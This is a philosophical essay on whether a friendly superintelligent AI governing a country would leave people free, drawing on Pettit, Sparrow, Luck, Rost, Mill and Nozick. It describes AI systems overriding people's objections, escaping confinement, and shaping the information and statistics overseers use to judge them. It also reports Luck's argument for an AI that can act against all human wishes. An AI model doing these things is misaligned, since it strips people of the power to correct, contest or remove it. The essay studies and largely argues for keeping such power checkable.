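The second step needs more support than he gives it. He calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence, and adopts it himself. Intelligence doesn't always bring power. Even the most intelligent prisoner usually can't escape, for example. A superintelligent AI might talk or hack its way out of confinement, but the claim that it would needs an argument. The step is much easier to accept for an AI steward, which already runs the courts and the budget and which, by stipulation, nobody can overrule.

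### Listening to reason and being hostage to it

One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly AI could ask people what they want before acting. It would be an executive rather than a legislature, finding the best way to carry out decisions that people had made for themselves. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reason and justify itself in terms its citizens accept. It must also be a hostage, meaning that it can't go ahead if they aren't persuaded. The citizens' ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it.

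Suppose the steward wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir. It holds hearings for two years, moves the dam twice, and finally drops the plan because the villagers' arguments are good. It has listened to reason as well as any government could. But if it had thought their arguments were bad, it would have built the dam, however many people remained unconvinced. A villager in a democracy may also lose her case and her house, but she and enough other people can vote out the government responsible.

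*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds a difficulty for republicans. When an institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. This works for a central bank because a parliament that couldn't set interest rates itself can still tell when the bank is failing and change the law. If an AI's power comes from the gap in ability between it and everyone else, redesigning the institution around it leaves the gap in place. The paper concludes that extending Pettit's theory to superintelligence will probably take new theoretical work, because he wasn't asking what it means to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms you.

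### An AI that never wants to harm us

Some formulations of the Friendly AI problem require a guarantee that the AI will never become unfriendly. It would start out wanting to serve human interests and would never want to change. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that if such an AI *did* want to eat us, it could, so we would still be in its power. Pettit's example of a master whose goodwill is certain raises the same issue, and the answer has the same strengths and weaknesses in both cases.

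Sparrow's other evidence is weaker in this case. He predicts that people would pander to the AI, as cats and dogs do to us, in case it turned against them, but people who knew it never would have no reason to pander. He also applies Pettit's eyeball test by asking whether people *feel* dominated, on the assumption that they are usually right about their relationships. A contented population under the steward would pass this version of the test, which is why Pettit asks whether people have good reason for fear rather than how they feel.

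He concedes that human freedom would survive if the AI *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that we could build such an AI, or that it would count as an agent if we did. He also points out that fixing an AI's motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests drifted away from our own.

This concession is hard to reconcile with what he says about benevolent dictators. He argues that a dictator who interferes only when it is in our interests still makes us unfree, because we can't resist him. An AI that was *unable* to act against our interests might interfere constantly, and we couldn't resist it either. To decide whether it would leave us free, we need to know whose idea of our interests the builders have put into it.

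Suppose a fisherman wants to go out in winter, but an AI that can't want anything it considers bad for him keeps his boat in the harbour, politely overruling his protests. The AI is still his master even though it is incapable of malice. In a passage from *On the People's Terms* that Luck quotes, Pettit calls interference based on the powerful party's own reading of your interests "an exemplar of domination". If the AI were instead unable to want to keep a boat in harbour over its owner's objection, it would untie the boat as soon as the fisherman objected. Nobody else would restrain the AI, but his refusal would stop it as reliably as a court order would.

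Pettit should probably accept that this second AI doesn't dominate the fisherman. He already makes an exception for a phobia that disables a master, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as counting external checks that put interference "cognitively off the menu". An incapacity that engineers built into an AI fits that description well.

An AI that could never override anyone's objection might not dominate us, but it could hardly govern a country. It couldn't collect a tax or settle a lawsuit. If a fisherman's crew refuse to sail and he wants the AI to make them, it has to disappoint either him or them. An AI that could override some objections would need a way of deciding which. Even an AI that could override none might be able to influence what people object to, in which case its inability to overrule them would give them little protection.

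### Masters and rivers

One could also argue that an AI would not be our master because it has no will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans such as Pettit hold that only agents can dominate, so storms and diseases dominate us only metaphorically, though we are vulnerable to them. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin argued similarly in *God and the State*, written in 1871, that there is no humiliation in being unable to disobey the laws of nature, because slavery requires an external master who gives commands. If an AI only follows its programming, perhaps living under it is more like living beside a river that nobody can cross than living under a master.

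Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in 2022 that government by algorithm could reduce domination. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) reports their three reasons: algorithms have no wills and so can't be dominating agents, they remove officials' discretion in applying the law, and they remove the effects of an official's mood, hunger or pride. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the algorithm's decisions and it doesn't "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton thinks today's advertising and social media algorithms fail this condition, because they give the companies that run them unaccountable power over users.

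Their argument is plausible for a loan formula, which is a rule that people apply to one another, but much less plausible for the steward. In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that a system is an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This definition doesn't require consciousness or free will. A river stops people who can't swim, but they can get past it by building a bridge because the river isn't trying to stop them. A steward that meant to keep people in the country would notice the bridge and close it, and if they took to boats, it would notice those too.

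An AI can be an agent even if there are things it can't want. Luck answers Sparrow's doubt about agency by pointing out that you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. The AI that keeps the fisherman at home can't wish him ill, but unlike a river, it can notice that he has found a second boat.

Even if a machine can't have a will, comparing it to the weather is misleading, because people build machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about laws and markets, which some philosophers think can dominate people by themselves. Most republicans reply that these structures only help some people dominate others. By that reasoning, a steward that had no will and that nobody controlled would dominate nobody, even while it kept an entire population from leaving. Such a steward would still be worrying, so this result would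 be a reason to revise the theory.

### A good God would also be a master

Luck mostly accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us, and asks whether that would be so bad. To show why this matters, he compares building such an AI to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the plane will probably take them where they want to go. If the best they could hope for was to be held by hijackers for a few traumatic days and then released, they would stay home whatever the odds of a crash. Likewise, if Sparrow is right that even friendly AI would be bad for us, we can refuse to build superintelligent AI without estimating how likely it is to be unfriendly.

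Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would always know what was best, and nothing irrational could stop him from doing it, so he would be perfectly good. But people couldn't overthrow him, however carefully he listened to their prayers, and they couldn't look him in the eye as an equal. Even if he never intervened in the world, he would still have the power to. So if we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist, by the same reasoning we shouldn't want a good God to exist. Luck expects this to trouble many people, including atheists who wish that there were a God.

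Bakunin wrote that a master remains a master "however liberal he may desire to show himself". Voltaire had said that if God did not exist, it would be necessary to invent him. Bakunin reversed this, saying that "if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him". He was equally hostile to human experts with power. He was happy to take a bootmaker's advice about boots, provided he could consult several and make up his own mind. If one man ever mastered all the sciences and tried to use this to impose his authority, Bakunin thought society would have to drive him out.

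Most people don't share Bakunin's hostility to God, so the comparison does count against Sparrow's view. But it counts less than it seems to, because we can want something to exist while regretting one of its effects. A believer may want God to exist so that the dead will live again and the wicked will face justice, and may think these are worth some loss of freedom. That doesn't show that there is no loss. The comparison refutes the claim that freedom outweighs everything else, but Sparrow doesn't claim this. He allows that we might sometimes be right to become pets.

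The AI also differs from God in that people would have to decide whether to create it and what to put it in charge of. God is good by definition in Swinburne's account, whereas an AI would be good only if its builders had succeeded in making it so. In a short reply to Luck, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) consider his proposal highly problematic if we understand how the AI works and even more so if we don't. People who couldn't understand how the AI reached its decisions would have to take its goodness on trust, and their own satisfaction would be poor evidence if the AI had helped to produce it.

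Luck adds that we could say the same about a distant alien civilization wise, kind and strong enough to rule us. He thinks it would be suspiciously self-centred to wish there were no such civilization. That seems right, but we can be glad the aliens exist and still prefer them not to have power over us. Kramer's gentle giant is similar, since she too leaves everyone alone, but the case is different if the aliens arrive and take over the courts.

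### Pettit's machine-like creatures

One of Pettit's remarks seems to favour Luck. In *Republicanism* (1997), after describing how a state should protect its citizens from one another and from itself, Pettit worried that he had written an unattainable wish-list. Perhaps, he said, only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a regime. Luck concedes that this may be only rhetoric to emphasize how hard it is for human beings to hold power. But he argues that the rhetoric works only because such wise, incorruptible creatures are more promising candidates than we are for establishing a free state. He infers that Pettit's intuition about a superintelligent AI may be the opposite of Sparrow's.

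This is a lot to infer from an aside. Pettit had just described a regime with many checks on the state's own power, and he was wondering whether anyone had the temperament to keep it going. His machine-like creatures would be reliable officials and citizens of a republic, who would obey the courts, publish the accounts and leave office when they lost an election. A football league might run more smoothly if all its referees were machines, but that wouldn't justify letting them rewrite the rules. The remark therefore lends some support to Sparks and Jayaram, who want algorithms to apply laws that citizens can still challenge, but none to a steward whose decisions nobody can overturn.

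### Two futures

Luck also argues directly that we shouldn't want to be completely free. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, people build a friendly superintelligent AI and use it to invent technologies that transform humanity. Despite the AI's efforts, the technologies make people decadent. To protect their lives of endless luxury, they decide to strike first at any alien civilization that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one.

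- In one future, the AI can't act against human interests. Humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life.
- In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack.

Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people and the AI in the first doesn't. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, not *maximally* free. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as we can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Such a power would weigh the good it could do against the freedom it would take away. It wouldn't stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but it would stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

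The first future is a problem for judging rulers by how satisfied their people are. Its people live in luxury, their AI never opposes them, and they would presumably rate it highly while they wiped out everyone else.

But in the second future, the AI needs the power to protect third parties, such as by grounding the warships. It doesn't have to choose anyone's career or keep the fisherman in harbour, and nothing in the story suggests that people would be better off if it could. Luck says in a footnote that we could restate his point in terms of paternalism, and that we should accept as much paternalism as is warranted. But paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and the people in his futures are about to exterminate somebody else.

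A republican can say that a power limited in this way takes away no freedom worth having. Pettit counts a choice as a basic liberty only if everyone can enjoy it at the same time. Speaking your mind passes this test, but killing your neighbours doesn't, because they couldn't then enjoy their liberties. If we extend the test to aliens, nobody has a basic liberty to destroy them. An AI that could do nothing except prevent such attacks would then leave people with all their basic liberties, and we could prefer the second future without wanting to be any less free.

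Luck could answer that the AI must be able to act even when every human objects, because in his story all of humanity is in the wrong and would veto the AI's decision if given the chance. This does show that we shouldn't want a veto over attempts to stop our own crimes. Someone arrested for burglary can't veto the arrest either, but he can appeal to a higher court if the police have the wrong man, while the people in Luck's story have nobody to appeal to.

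Luck tells us that the AI is right, but the people in the story know only that it has grounded their ships. Suppose there are a thousand civilizations like ours, and ten of them are planning an attack. Each has an AI that always stops a real attack, but has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a peaceful fleet for a hostile one. The AIs will stop all ten attacks and about 20 of the 990 peaceful fleets, so about two thirds of their interventions will be mistakes. Luck could reasonably say that preventing ten exterminations justifies grounding 20 peaceful fleets. Mistakes would do much more harm if each AI responded by taking permanent control of everything its people did. The possibility of error is therefore a much stronger objection to a general power that nobody can check than to a narrow power to stop attacks.

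### Parents and children

Luck argues that accepting a dominator isn't extraordinary, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children. Preventing this would require ensuring that parents could never, with impunity, use power over their children in ways that didn't serve the children's interests. Gheaus thinks that would harm children too much, because they need adequate care and intimacy, which a family can't provide if somebody is always watching. She therefore recommends the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" available. Luck compares this to optimal freedom, since children should be as free as they can be, given that their parents do and should dominate them.

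He accepts that children's mental capacities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. It does show that, but Gheaus's reasons for permitting it don't apply to the steward. A father and daughter need some privacy to be close, and an inspector in their home would spoil it. Nobody needs to be close to the body that sets the taxes, so auditing it does no such harm. If we applied her principle to governments, we would look for the least dominating arrangement that still provided good hospitals and courts, and we would need a strong reason to accept one that nobody could check.

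In most countries, teachers and doctors notice bruises and courts can remove a child, so parents have far less unchecked power over their children than the steward has over its people.

The comparison with parents also misstates why parents have authority if it suggests that the cleverer party should be in charge. A dull father is still responsible for his brilliant six-year-old because she can't yet cook, sign a lease or see why she shouldn't get into a stranger's car. He can, though he may do much of it badly. Most adults can also run their own lives adequately, and they don't lose this ability when something much cleverer comes along.

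Most importantly, a good parent's power shrinks as the child grows up, and it is meant to end. A grown woman can tell her parents that they were far too strict, and they can no longer punish her for it. Tocqueville complained that the gentle despotism he described tried to keep people children forever. The steward's people could never match a superintelligent AI's ability, so if its greater ability justified its power over them, that power would never end.

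## Whether consent or a power of removal would change the verdict

Unlike children, who never agree to their parents' power over them, a nation of adults could agree to an AI steward's. In a referendum, for example, 97 per cent of voters, all well informed and sincerely satisfied, might choose to put the steward in charge permanently. If masters are objectionable because they rule without permission, the vote would seem to remove the objection.

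### The contract Mill would not enforce

In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers a man who sells himself as a slave. English law would not enforce such a contract, and Mill had to explain why, since he thought society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. Mill says we normally let a man make his own choices out of regard for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least endurable. Neither reason applies to the sale. The man gives up every later use of his liberty in one act, and Mill concludes that it "is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". Once the man has signed, his staying with his master is also no longer evidence that he wants to be there.

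Mill would let anyone serve a master, but he wants the courts to refuse to help the master keep a servant who tries to leave. One could object that people make other choices they can't undo, such as having a child or giving away a kidney, and Nozick thought a free society would let a man sell himself. But under Mill's rule, a contented servant can still stay for the rest of his life. He may get a lower price, because buyers pay more for someone who can't quit. Otherwise, the rule affects him only if he wants to leave, and then it protects him.

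The same is true of the referendum. If people remain satisfied with the steward, a clause making it irremovable will have no effect. If they don't, they will be bound by an opinion they no longer hold. Their satisfaction is a good reason to keep the steward in office, but not to make it irremovable.

The voters would also be consenting on behalf of the 3 per cent who disagreed and everyone not yet born. Mill says that a man's freedom to run his own life gives him no right to run someone else's by pretending that it is his own business. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) makes a similar point about a robot ruler with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens might wish. He argues that unless later generations can decide whether to keep it, they will be subject to the will of the people who introduced it. Pettit also doubts that any robot could keep the law up to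 date as technology and people's interests change. That doubt looks weaker now, but his point about later generations doesn't depend on it.

### Ulysses and the passport

People sometimes have good reason to make it hard for themselves to change their minds. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. A defender of the steward could say that a people who feared their own panics might bind themselves in the same way.

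Pettit gives a more everyday example with the same structure. You keep flying abroad on impulse at weekends, which you can't afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When you demand it on Friday, he refuses. He has interfered with you, but Pettit thinks he doesn't dominate you, because he is acting on terms that you set. Goldwater denies that people can be free despite interference. When republicans cite government regulations as an example, he replies that the regulations do interfere, but protect people from greater interference.

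Ulysses differs from a slave who consents to slavery because he decides what the sailors may do to him and when they must stop. They may keep him at the mast until the ship has passed the Sirens, but they may not sell him or steer for Egypt. The slave has agreed that somebody else will make all such decisions. Consent can't be the difference, because some slaves consented too. Pettit mentions foreigners in ancient Rome who accepted slavery more or less voluntarily in return for being taken to live in the city. The ability to back out at any moment can't be the difference either, because Ulysses can't back out while the song lasts.

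Even good terms need a means of enforcement. While Ulysses is tied up, he is at the mercy of his crew, and his instructions wouldn't help if they decided to rob him. You are in a better position when a friend holds your passport, because you could report the friend to the police and apply for a new passport.

The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers on terms rather like those Ulysses gave his crew, who had to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A dictator could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which Tony Rost published in April 2026, recalls that Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the arrangement worked partly because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.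 A steward appointed for good would never have to give up power.

### Nozick's nine stages

If agreeing to have a master doesn't make people free, perhaps having a vote does. In "The Tale of the Slave," a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine being the slave in the following story.

1. A brutal master beats you whenever he likes.
2. A kinder master beats you only for breaking his stated rules, and gives you some free time.
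3. He divides things among his slaves on decent grounds, such as need and merit.
4. He makes you work for him only three days a week.
5. He lets you take a job in the city and send him three sevenths of your wages. He can still call you back in an emergency, change his share, and forbid risky pastimes such as mountain climbing.
6. He lets his 10,000 other slaves decide all these matters by vote, but you have no vote.
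7. The 10,000 let you join their discussions and try to persuade them.
8. They promise to count your vote if they are tied, which has never happened.
9. They count your vote along with theirs.

Nozick then asks which of these changes made it no longer the story of a slave. Even if the master can't take back the power he gave away at the sixth stage, Nozick says, you have merely exchanged him for "one 10,000-headed master". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) presents the tale as the second of two allegories about a form of government that inevitably violates people's rights.

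The philosopher Roderick Long thinks Nozick's intended answer is that none of the changes ended your slavery. In *A Heap of Slavery*, he defends the tale against the suspicion that it is only a trick with small steps, like the puzzle in which adding one pebble never seems to turn a few pebbles into a heap, yet enough pebbles make one. Long replies that each pebble makes the pile a little more like a heap, whereas Nozick wants us to see that none of his stages makes the slave's life any more like freedom.

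That depends on what freedom is. Berlin would see a large gain in freedom at the fifth stage, when you can live and work where you please. Kolodny could say that your slavery ends at the ninth, because until then everyone else has a say that you lack. Your vote will rarely change the result. If the other 10,000 voted by tossing coins, they would tie about once in 125 votes, and in real elections ties are much rarer. But the same is true of everyone else's vote, and it is odd to call the others your masters when none of them has any more power than you.

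A republican can agree with Nozick about the first five stages, since everything you gain in them is a favour, and even that the ninth stage isn't enough to make you free. Pettit thinks that a state controlled by the collective will of a majority will probably dominate the people who don't share that will. Rousseau told outvoted citizens that they had been mistaken about the general will, which was also their own, but Pettit sees no reason why they should believe this. The citizens in Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson have established ways to restrain their government but no established way to gang up on one person, whereas Nozick's 10,000 voters can gang up on you at any meeting by voting to forbid whatever you enjoy.

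So the best republican answer is that the tale stops too early. A tenth stage might protect your speech, religion and choice of work from the majority. An eleventh might let you challenge its decisions in court, and a twelfth might prevent it from ever taking away your vote. Domination comes in degrees, so republicans don't need to name the exact stage at which slavery ends. Nozick would probably still object to your having to pay three sevenths of your wages, but that is an objection to taxation, which a free person could also make.

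### Terms that the people set

The friend with your passport takes instructions from one person, whereas a government has millions of citizens who disagree. They could never agree unanimously on its terms, so Pettit looks for a kind of control they could share. In *On the People's Terms*, he argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they have an equally shared form of control over it. The book's chapter *Democratic control* sets three conditions on their influence:

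- It must be individualized, so that each citizen has an equal share in it.
- It must be unconditioned, so that it doesn't depend on the government's goodwill.
- It must be efficacious, meaning strong enough to push the government in a direction acceptable to everyone who is willing to live on equal terms with others.

Pettit's 2019 chapter gives a good example of influence that fails the second condition. In 1766, after American complaints, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the Americans. The colonists got what they had asked for, but Parliament had reserved the right to refuse them next time. The steward treated the villagers the same way when it dropped its plan for a reservoir that it could have built anyway.

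Pettit also imagines a committee that runs a country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. It still dominates the citizens, because nobody forces it to decide this way. He then adds institutions such as elections, courts, auditors and public protest, which make it harder for the committee to decide any other way. In his 2024 chapter he adds independent media, a bureau of statistics and a budget office. The committee's decisions might not change, but it would now be making them on the people's terms.

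Pettit proposes the "tough-luck test" to judge whether such control is strong enough. Suppose the government makes a decision you dislike, such as a zoning change that lowers the value of your house. If citizens have adequate control over the government, you can regard the decision as bad luck, like hail damage to the roof, and not as the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to you. Otherwise, you have reason for resentment.

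As with the eyeball test, Pettit must mean that you have good reason to regard the decision as bad luck, not just that you do. Contented people might put everything down to luck, including decisions that a steward made without considering them. The test also becomes harder to pass as losses accumulate. A neighbourhood that loses one zoning decision may have been unlucky, but after forty losses in a row, its residents should start to wonder whether the planners are treating them fairly.

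### Overseers who cannot follow the work

Rost doubts that any such control would work over a superintelligent AI. He considers an AI with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to their treaties. In his example, the constitution lets human institutions suspend or replace the AI, and its authority lapses unless they regularly renew it. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He still thinks the arrangement fails, because a formal power to override the AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

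He compares the AI with a central bank. A bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, they can't follow its explanations. They also can't tell whether its results are better than those they would have got without it, so they don't know when to replace it. The checks all fail together because they depend on the overseers' judgement. The AI may even be able to anticipate and influence the statistics they use to judge it. Meanwhile, its apparent success gives legislatures a reason to hand it more work.

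Rost admits that his tests come from democratic and republican theory, so they may seem rigged to make a superintelligence fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and emergency powers doing worse on ease of correction. That answers the charge of rigging, but Arneson would still ask whether the AI governed well. Rost's reply to someone like Arneson is that judging results also requires an independent standard, which the overseers may have lost.

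The argument shows that an override isn't enough by itself, but an override may still be useful. People often dismiss experts whose work they can't follow. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell that her knee still hurts, and she can go to another surgeon. People can also check some answers they couldn't have found, such as a finished sudoku. If voters really can dismiss the AI, even for a silly reason, it stays in office only as long as they allow it. Their influence is then unconditioned, in Pettit's sense, though it may be too clumsy to be efficacious.

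Rost's argument is most convincing when the harm is slow or hidden. If an AI is running down a pension fund that will be empty in forty years, nobody feels the harm yet. He suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, and having several AIs check one another. The second suggestion would help only if the AIs made different mistakes. Three AI auditors trained by the same firm on the same data might all miss the same shortfall.

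### One country under four arrangements

A single case makes the disagreements easier to see. An AI governs a country of ten million people, 97 per cent of whom are sincerely satisfied with their lives and with its rule. Like Nozick's master, it has banned mountain climbing, because rescuers kept dying. The country's climbers are among the 300,000 people who aren't satisfied. The four versions of the case have the same laws, including the ban, and differ only in the people's power over the AI.

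1. The people have no means of removing the AI.
2. They vote every five years on whether to keep it, but it can ignore the result.
3. The vote is binding, but the AI supplies all the news, statistics and schooling.
4. The vote is binding, the press and the statisticians are independent, and a trained civil service is ready to take over.

| Arrangement | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit | A welfarist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
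| No removal | Climbers are unfree to climb, and people who don't want to climb lose no freedom | Everyone has lost the option of climbing | The AI dominates everyone | Good, as long as the AI stays good |
| Vote it can ignore | The same | The same | The AI dominates everyone | Slightly better, if the vote tells the AI about problems |
| Binding vote, AI's information | The same | The same, or worse if the AI lies about people's options | The AI still dominates people, though perhaps less | Little protection and some risk of mistakes |
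| Binding vote, independent information and an alternative | The same | The same | Little or no domination, if the climbers can contest the ban | Depends on the cost of mistakes |

Hobbes and Berlin each give the same verdict on all four arrangements because neither definition of freedom depends on who controls the AI. Berlin could still recommend the fourth as a safer way to protect people's options, but he wouldn't say it made them freer today. A welfarist who counts only present satisfaction will also rate the four equally. One who also counts future satisfaction will care about what happens if the AI, or whatever replaces it, gets worse.

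For Pettit, a vote that the AI can ignore is like the petition against the Stamp Act. Such a vote would fail his second condition even if the AI had honoured every result so far.

The third arrangement is harder to judge. The AI can't ignore the vote, but it decides what voters know, and by Williams's principle we should discount any approval it produced. Even if it has never lied, voters are relying on its goodwill for the truth. They may also have no workable alternative. If only the AI can run the water pumps, for example, dismissing it would leave them without water. Mill warned in *On Liberty* that if a government ran the railways, banks and universities and employed everyone who worked in them, a free press and an elected legislature would leave the country free only in name. He added that a more skilful and efficient administration would make this worse.

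The fourth arrangement solves both problems for the majority, but it doesn't by itself help the climbers. They make up at most 3 per cent of the country and will probably lose every vote, so if they can only vote, the other 9.7 million people are their master. Pettit could tell them that the ban was tough luck only if they could also challenge it in court, argue against it in the newspapers, and get an answer that took their interests as seriously as anyone else's. They might still lose, because the deaths of rescuers are a good argument for the ban.

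Because people can overrule the AI in this last version, it is closer to an administrator they have hired and keep rehiring than to a steward in the full sense.

### A power that nobody uses

The power to vote an AI out can keep people free even if they never use it, because the AI's position still depends on them. This holds even if the AI wins every vote for a hundred years and would have behaved just as well without the vote. Someone could object that the vote then made no difference, since the country would have had the same ruler and the same laws without it. But by that reasoning the kind master's unused power made no difference either, even though it leaves the slave dependent on him.

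The vote also makes their satisfaction more informative. Mill said that once a man can't leave his master, his staying is no evidence that he wants to. If people could have replaced the AI twenty times and never did, that is much better evidence that they want it than a single referendum their great-grandparents held.

But an unused power can decay. After fifty years of easy victories for the AI, people may stop paying for newspapers, and the civil servants who know how to run the pumps may retire without training anyone. The country would then have slipped from the fourth arrangement into the third without changing any laws. Pettit argues that elections are worth holding even when they don't pick the best candidates, because they remind people of their power and commit sincere participants to defending the free flow of information. A country with an AI administrator might also need to switch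 it off for a week every year to test whether people could manage without it.

### Dismissing a good ruler by mistake

A defender of the steward can point out that voters make mistakes, and that losing an excellent government would be a disaster. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 countries have good AIs and 100 have bad ones. With independent information, voters dismiss 80 per cent of the bad AIs and 5 per cent of the good ones, so 80 bad AIs and 45 good ones are removed. If the AIs supply all the information, voters might dismiss only 5 per cent of either kind, removing 5 bad AIs and 45 good ones. In that second case, a welfarist might well prefer to have no vote.

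With independent information, the answer depends partly on how common bad AIs are. If there were only 10 among the thousand, voters would dismiss 8 of them and about 50 good ones. A welfarist who trusted the builders that much could reasonably oppose the vote, but would need a better reason for that trust than the AIs' popularity. The answer also depends on how long each mistake lasts. Voters who dismiss a good AI can bring it back at the next election if nobody has dismantled it, while people who can't remove a bad one may be stuck with it permanently.

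A country could also reduce mistakes easily by holding two votes a year apart and dismissing the AI only if it lost both. If the errors in the two votes were independent, the thousand countries would dismiss about 2 of the 900 good AIs and 64 of the 100 bad ones. Real errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a false scandal can last longer than a year, and the delay would give a bad AI time to make itself harder to remove. But like the week's notice for the passport, the rule protects people from their own impulses on terms that they set and can change, so a people who fear their own panics don't need a ruler they can never remove.

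Delay won't help if the people are determined to do something terrible, as were the people in Luck's story who would have dismissed their AI for grounding the warships. Elected governments already pose the same danger, and courts, treaties and other countries limit it only imperfectly.

Pettit would accept some mistakes to keep shared control. He says that if a government under shared control fails to prevent a recession, its citizens have reason to change the policy or the government, but hardly any reason to give up their control. A welfarist will want to know how bad the recession was. If mistakenly dismissing an AI would kill a million people because nobody else could run the hospitals, that is a reason to make dismissal slow, and an even better reason to train people to run the hospitals before appointing the AI.
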